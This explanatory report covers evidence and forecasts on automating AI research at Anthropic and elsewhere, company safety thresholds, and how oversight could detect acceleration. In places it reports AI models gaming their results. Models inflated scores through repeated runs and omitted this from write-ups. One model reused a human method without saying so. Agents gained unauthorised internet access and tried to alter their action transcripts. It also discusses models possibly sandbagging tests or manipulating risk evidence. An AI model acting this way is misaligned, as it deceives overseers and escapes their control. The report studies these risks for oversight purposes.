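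There is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence of how much. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

### Tests of open-ended research

Company data cannot easily show what agents could do alone, because people take part in most of the work. Researchers have therefore given agents whole projects and compared their results with those of humans.

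The most favourable result is from Anthropic's April 2026 study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. The agents' 800 hours of work used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour.

However, the agents worked about ten times as many hours as the humans, since two people working normal hours for a week put in about 80 hours. What the agents found also transferred poorly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys, possibly because agents that try many ideas and keep whatever raises the score will keep some that work only on the models and data in the test. The score did not measure whether a result would hold elsewhere, which a researcher has to judge.

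Epoch AI's test was harder, because agents had to match an idea that human researchers had already shown to work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for training a language model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, or about four months on one GPU, and neither had internet access. Epoch AI compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In this method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

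On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain over a strong existing baseline, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's work, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, according to the full report (Owen, 2026), which is effectively no improvement.

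Both models also exaggerated their success by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best results. Training involves some randomness, so the best of many runs will usually beat the average even if the new method does nothing. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. A laboratory that used such agents would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

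Knowing the human method did not fully solve the problem. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper's text in a separate experiment. Agents can therefore struggle to carry out a research idea as well as to think of one. When an experiment fails, a researcher has to decide whether the idea or the code is wrong, which can't be determined from an automatic score.

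The test used only one paper, and the comparison favours the humans because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had succeeded, while many human attempts to invent a training method fail. The test is good evidence that these models could not reliably make such a discovery with that budget, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Salvaggio cites this experiment, in which agents kept to their approach when it was plainly failing. Two cases are very few, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly, although expert judgement is also how research normally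 gets accepted. A related post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that the benchmarks behind much of the excitement about RSI cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. The best two scored about the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but their scores differed by 17 percentage points when people graded their work. A given rise in the index, such as the one METR measured at Anthropic, may therefore correspond to quite different gains in useful research.

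### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly, using real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better 51 per cent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time.

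Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had done badly in them, which favours the models. When it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both figures are right, a model that replaced the researcher at every step would improve more decisions than it worsened only if at least two thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still evidence that models are getting better at such decisions. But the test covers only single steps in a project that a human had already chosen, which is easier than choosing the project.

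Other signs suggest that AI systems' judgement is improving. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which ideas would work. They also describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops generally accept less developed work than the main conference, so this shows that AI can produce a presentable paper but not that it can choose important questions.

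The evidence suggests that AI systems are very good at carrying out specified work, especially if a program can score it quickly, and weaker at choosing questions, recognising that an approach has failed and judging whether a result means anything. Reliable feedback seems to matter more than whether the task is to come up with ideas or to execute them. The models in Epoch AI's test had trouble with both. In the supervision study, agents could propose their own hypotheses and do well because every attempt produced a score. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, people made the final judgement, and the agents did badly.

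Research can speed up while people still make the important choices, partly because AI reduces the time it takes to implement an idea. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. A laboratory can partly make up for poor judgement by testing ten ideas instead of choosing the best one in advance. This works well when each test needs little compute, but much less well when a test needs a large share of the company's chips, because someone then has to decide which ideas to test.

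## When the threshold might be reached

Forecasts of the threshold range from early 2027 to 2030 or later, partly because forecasters mean different things by it. Most estimate when agents will be able to do AI research, while others estimate when companies will stop using people for it or when progress will become several times faster.

### Extending the trend in task length

The measure people extrapolate most often is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. To measure it, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models.

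In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with a revised set of tasks. The doubling time for the whole period barely changed, at 196.5 days, but for models since 2023 it was 130.8 days, or a little over four months. Chan and colleagues put it at about three months since 2024. If that continues, they tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI systems will complete research projects that take an expert several months.

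The date depends on the starting point, the target and the doubling time. A target of three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success in April 2026, and getting from 16 to 500 takes five doublings. But a company would probably want better odds before relying on an agent. The horizon for 80 per cent success reached 3 hours that month (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), and getting from there to 500 takes about 7.4 doublings.

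| Doubling time | Three-month projects, 50 per cent success | Three-month projects, 80 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 4 months | December 2027 | October 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2029 | August 2030 |

Chan and colleagues' date fits the 80 per cent column best. If task length doubled every three months, it would grow from 3 hours to about 1,200 hours, or roughly seven months of work, by mid-2028. Year-long projects would take two more doublings, making every date in the table 6, 8 or 14 months later, depending on the doubling time.

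The starting point is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or nearly 15 months at four months per doubling. The doubling time is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

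Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard, though. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed that easy stretch in about 2024, which could make recent progress look faster than it was. But the easy stretch can't explain all of the recent growth, because the horizon then rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to about 5 hours that November, doubling roughly every three months.

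A bigger problem for the extrapolation is that METR's measure may overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on that measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap stayed constant, the dates in the 80 per cent column would be about 20 months later (just over five doublings at four months each). Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would delay them further.

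Most of METR's tasks also have results that a program can check. Its November 2026 update added some that need judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The table is therefore evidence about only part of the capability threshold, because an agent that could finish long, well-specified projects might still be unable to choose which projects to pursue.

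### What people inside the companies expect

Jack Clark of Anthropic estimates at least a 60 per cent chance that AI R&D will happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. For that to happen, AI agents would have to be able to do the work and companies would have to let them.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might fail completely to meet these goals. These are capability targets, and an automated researcher could work alongside people for years without replacing all of them.

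Clark and OpenAI's leaders can see models that outsiders can't, but their companies depend on investors who expect rapid progress. Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put their names to a more cautious paper by Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues expect much more automation over the next few years and treat full automation in that time as a possibility to take seriously.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

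*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes AI progress from 2025 to the end of 2027. In the final year, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The authors considered this the most likely course of events, but their median dates for these milestones were later.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule and that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At 65 per cent, the scenario's final year would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent.

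Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead have moved their dates back and forth. They define an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought an 80 per cent time horizon of one year would be enough, instead of three years. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, and no measurement can yet settle which figure is right. By August, all three doubted that time horizons could give a reliable date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they wrote that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and they began to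 use revenue and engineers' speed-ups as well.

Then METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. This capability threshold is close to what Ajeya Cotra calls parity, and people could still be useful when it is reached. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

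They used several methods:

- Extending the recent improvement in models' research taste, meaning their skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its R&D is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, which is how they interpret METR's findings.

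The methods agree, but they are less independent than they appear, because several use data from Anthropic and the forecasters name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their forecast. The February date is the least reliable. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance, so the date comes from a small set of unusual simulations. Progress may be faster than the forecasters thought, or the model may be wrong. They looked for an error but reached no firm conclusion. METR also said it would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up was only 1.3 times, which would conflict much less with the model.

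Drawing on the same report, Mowshowitz goes further. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

### Asking researchers and forecasters

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

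Most (seventeen) expected AI to progress from a coding assistant to a system that handles parts of a project, and eventually to one that runs the whole research cycle. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Participants disagreed about what reaching the threshold would require. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought producing ideas would be easy but recognising the good ones would be hard.

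Participants explained the split differently. Some at the companies said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and sceptics pointed out that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a frontier developer, so agreement inside the companies is weaker evidence than it looks.

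The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view, because the authors found the 182 people they invited partly through papers on self-improvement and personal recommendations. The interviews are also old by the field's standards. One participant treated a 40-hour time horizon as a milestone about five doublings away, and by April 2026, with Mythos Preview, the time horizon had doubled more than three times.

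METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, gives probabilities for a speed-up in AI progress. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI or in forecasting it, and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions. The survey asked how likely it was that observed AI progress in some two-year period before 2029 would match that of the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress in effective compute, which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

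Anthropic's doubled pace does not settle that question. METR measured it on a different scale, against a more recent baseline and at a single company. There were also so few participants that one or two different answers could have changed the medians considerably.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

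Most forecasters expected the 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it did so about eight months earlier. Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

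Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median was basically right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. Respondents expected AI to score 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7 per cent. The forecast was far too low only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where it missed by 20 percentage points.

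Todd's results are a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' figure of 8 per cent. They are a weaker reason to expect automated research soon, because the largest errors were on tasks whose answers a program or a proof can check. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Someone who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may therefore still be right about how long AI will take to learn to choose research questions.

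### From automation to acceleration

Even if we knew exactly when AI research would be automated, we would not know whether or when runaway progress would follow. That also depends on the returns to research effort and on limits such as the compute available for experiments.

If AI took over all AI research in mid-2028, the tenfold pace would arrive near the end of 2029 on the estimates that Chan and colleagues use. If the returns were only 1, that pace would never arrive, but the automated workforce would still grow quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that at the current rate of efficiency gains, it would become 100 times as large within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

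Acceleration could also start before the date forecast for full automation, while people still do part of the work.

Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. People who agree on when research will be automated can still disagree about whether that is possible.

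In its pilot study, METR asked participants to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose from 8 to 18 per cent, but the experts' median hardly moved, from 20 to 20.5 per cent. METR also asked participants to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts in the study thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

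## Whether anyone would notice the threshold being reached

A forecast of the threshold can be checked only if someone can tell when AI research has crossed it. The developer is best placed to tell, because it has the models, the staff and the records. Outside auditors and governments mostly see what the developer shows them, and rival states see less unless they spy.

Even a developer can be late to notice that its own work has accelerated. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in a filing to investors on 2 November 2026 that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration in its work until afterwards. Eight days later, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met its safety policy's threshold for automated AI research.

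### Where the companies drew the line

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company names capabilities that would make AI much more dangerous and sets out how it will respond if its models reach them. Anthropic published the first in 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives two ways to meet the threshold for AI research. The first requires that Anthropic's models be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second requires that Anthropic observe or expect AI progress at twice its normal pace, that automation be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and that the trend look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

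Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years' worth would be 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough to achieve that in one year.

In July, Anthropic also said how it would treat a hypothetical case that people had raised in discussion. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it again. Anthropic would then depend heavily on AI for its research, yet progress would be no faster than before. The company would not count the threshold as met, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It says the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

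The wording has changed several times:

| Version | Anthropic's threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or it can dramatically accelerate AI progress |
| February 2026 | AI can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | AI can replace all research staff, or progress runs at twice its normal pace, plausibly because of automation |

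The February version dropped the lower of the two 2025 levels. Since then, Anthropic has had no official threshold at which it must declare that AI can do a junior researcher's job, although it says earlier and more easily measured ones might be sensible.

Other companies defined the threshold differently. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework said a model would reach the highest level of AI self-improvement if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and the pace lasted for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had two levels. One was AI that substantially accelerated AI progress, though the framework didn't specify by how much. The other was AI that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

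A doubled pace would therefore meet Anthropic's speed test, arguably meet Google DeepMind's, and fall far short of OpenAI's. OpenAI's test also had a built-in delay. By the time a company could be sure that a fivefold pace had lasted three months, it would have made as much progress as 15 months at the old speed would have brought.

### What the companies promised to do

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised that if a model reached the highest level, the company would stop further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls strict enough for such a model.

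Anthropic's policy used to imply something similar. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Under its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for instance, it could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, writing for the AI policy organisation GovAI, explain that this implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready, and that Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026.

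Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing its rules. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The old rules also gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Reaching the threshold could go unnoticed because the evidence is usually unclear, and a company that would have to stop has a reason to conclude that the threshold hasn't been reached. A promise to halt is therefore more likely to work if someone outside the company decides when it applies. If the company drops the promise, it can more easily admit to reaching the threshold, but the admission has fewer consequences.

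People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always have revised the policy, though people could easily think the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because an earlier footnote let it lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

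The current policy promises several pieces of work at the threshold:

- ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats from staff and from other AI systems
- systematic assessments of Claude's alignment
- better internal testing for ways around the company's safeguards
- public reports on all of this, reviewed by at least one outside expert

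According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed its goal for internal testing in October 2026, almost three months early.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead over every competitor but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic can't match them. Both promises depend on good information about other companies' unreleased models, which Anthropic warns it will often lack. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

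In the November filing, Anthropic also told investors that it had no plan to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically feasible. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, adds that the company was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control. Anthropic's statement of its current plans is weaker than a promise, but it concerns full RSI more directly than the threshold does.

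### How METR and Anthropic judged the same evidence

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to apply such a threshold. In February 2026 it published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

Much of the evidence came from a staff survey, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, which the speed test is meant to detect.

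METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time of its review, it had other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. The lack of such reports is evidence only because the public could use the model, so it would not help in assessing a model that stayed inside the company.

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered the company's models as of 15 July. In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed what it called Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

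Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the July models had not crossed the threshold, so "plausible" did not mean likely. One difficulty was that Anthropic's private estimate was only just below the threshold, though Brinsa notes that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR thought "roughly twofold" would have been a more informative description of the acceleration in the public report than "less than twofold".

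Choosing a baseline was also difficult. Under the policy, Anthropic has to compare its current pace with the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Its progress had already sped up in 2025, and it was fairly confident that this initial increase came from causes other than AI. But it believed that AI had been a key factor in keeping the faster pace going.

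For example, suppose progress ran at a speed of 1 in 2024 and rose to 1.3 in 2025 because the company hired more people. If the speed is now 2.2, it has more than doubled since 2024 but is only 1.7 times the 2025 speed. Two honest people with the same figures could disagree about whether the company had reached the threshold, depending on whether they thought AI contributed to the 2025 increase.

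By November, METR's wider investigation had put the pace in October at about double. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic made its declaration five days after METR's report. The company said it based that view on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

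The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the new model's tests and risks. In it, the company said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

It is less clear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. Some of the policy's strongest provisions are tied to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the AI research threshold. One of them requires Anthropic to obtain a full outside review of a heavily redacted report. If the company has met the threshold but no particular model has, these provisions may not yet apply. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

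Readers can't judge the declaration for themselves either. It rests on forecasts, and METR says Anthropic did not let it discuss forecasts of future models' results. The filing does not name the models or give the expected acceleration or the date. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

RSI will probably build up through many small gains, as the Institute for Security and Technology expects, so observers will have to judge when a steadily rising quantity has passed a line somebody chose. These arguments over baselines would hardly matter if RSI arrived in one sudden step. The tools for measuring that quantity work less well as the models improve.

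A test can only distinguish between models that fail some of it. If the hardest task takes a skilled person 16 hours, a model that can handle 16-hour tasks and one that can handle 160-hour tasks will both score close to full marks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached this point. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR described AI research abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their update on public models.

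Harder tests take time to make. Evaluators learn how long a task takes by timing people doing it, so a three-month project takes at least three months to time. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow by about two thirds in those three months. Evaluators also need experts who are free for that long and a reliable way to judge the results.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that deliberately performed badly could make a company think the threshold was further away than it was. No one has shown that this has happened with tests of AI research, but Anthropic's policy recommends preparing for it. At the threshold, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments, so Anthropic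 recommends that developers carefully consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

Chan and colleagues describe a small example of such tampering, in which OpenAI agents that had gained unauthorised internet access during a security test also tried to alter the transcripts of their actions.

A company can also lose track of its own systems without any deception. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Those filters are much easier to check than the causes of research progress. Anthropic also warned investors that as Claude speeds up more of its work, the company might lose sight of some processes, which could become hard for any group of people to understand and control.

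### What auditors and governments can see

Outsiders face a further problem because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders being able to see it. At Anthropic, the acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models. Peter Wildeford, an analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, adds that companies can run their models with far more compute than an ordinary customer can. An outsider who tests the same model on a small budget may therefore underestimate what it does for its developer.

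What an auditor can detect depends heavily on its access. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days. METR asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development, but it was not checking compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. Testing a finished model is a poor way to detect such acceleration, because most of the evidence is in the company's records. METR could use those records in its longer investigation that autumn.

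Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR published. METR could still disclose that it had used redacted evidence and share its main conclusions about risk, so Anthropic could not simply reverse those conclusions. But because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR as well as Anthropic.

Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend on it for revenue or reputation. The policy requires a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, can also request one. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report.

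Governments could require companies to disclose more, but current laws give them little of the information they would need. Williams and Freund note that California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for safety and security reports. Chan and colleagues find that existing rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify which indicators a company must report. A company could therefore meet its legal duties with a general account of its risks, without stating how much of its research AI does.

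They want companies to give governments and auditors standard reports on three subjects. The first is whether an explosion is possible. To judge this, economists need to estimate the returns to research effort, which requires data on how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The second is signs that an explosion has begun, such as the share of research contributions made by AI and the rate at which algorithms improve. The third is how companies oversee their internal AI systems, where those systems take part in important decisions, and what has gone wrong.

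Securities law has so far produced some of the clearest public statements. Anthropic told investors about its late discovery and its threshold because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company not raising money this way would have had less reason to disclose either. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's more direct proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### What to measure

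A company or government that wants to detect the threshold has to decide what to track. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics, including these:

| Metric | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research skill | Models that are able to do the work | Whether anyone uses them for it |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | Real differences in performance | Changes that happen while the trial is running |
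| Staff surveys | A change across the whole company | The true size of the change, since people misjudge how much AI helps them |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | People handing over judgement | People approving decisions they don't understand |
| How researchers spend their time | Tasks that people have stopped doing | The quality of the AI's work |
| Reviews of past oversight | Mistakes that got past human reviewers | Mistakes that nobody has found |
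| Incidents of AI subversion | AI systems working against their overseers | Successful concealment |
| Number of researchers | A company that needs fewer people | Automation at a company that is still hiring |
| How compute is divided | Chips moving from experiments to agents | What the agents achieve |
| Capital share of research spending | Money moving from staff to machines | Whether machines do more or just cost more |
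| Lists of AI permissions | What AI may do without asking | What it does with those permissions |

The best mix of metrics depends on the reading of the threshold. Skill tests and trials address the capability reading. Time records, permission lists and data on high-stakes decisions address the practice reading, because they show whether people still do a needed part of the work. None of these metrics directly measures whether the loop sustains itself. The figures on compute and spending would help researchers estimate that, but only with models as uncertain as the ones they already use.

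The metrics are more useful in combination. A rise in high-stakes decisions made with AI might be harmless if the AI makes them well, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues would be seriously concerned if reviewers were also finding more defects in AI-generated work. Likewise, staff growth is weak evidence about automation without records of how the new people spend their time.

The most revealing metrics tend to be the hardest to collect. Counting researchers is simple, and outsiders can attempt it from public sources. Reviewing past work for errors that people missed takes more effort than any other oversight metric. Some of the data is also commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect companies' secrets, but they could hide one company pulling far ahead.

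Several of the metrics are about what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap because agents produce more work for people to review, and researchers who no longer write code lose the detailed knowledge that would help them spot mistakes. But agents also leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. A developer that used the logs and monitoring well could understand its automated research better than it understood research done by people.

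### How far research gets during a delay

Even good measurements take time, and the faster research moves, the more progress a lab makes before the results are published. METR began its investigation on 12 August 2026 and published it twelve weeks later. If Anthropic was working at double its earlier speed, it made as much progress in those twelve weeks as it would previously have made in 24. At ten times the earlier speed, it would have made more than two years' worth.

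| Delay | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks, METR's investigation | 24 weeks | 2.3 years |
| 16 weeks, from the date the August report covers to METR's review of it | 32 weeks | 3.1 years |
| 7 months, the longest wait for a scheduled risk report | 14 months | 5.8 years |

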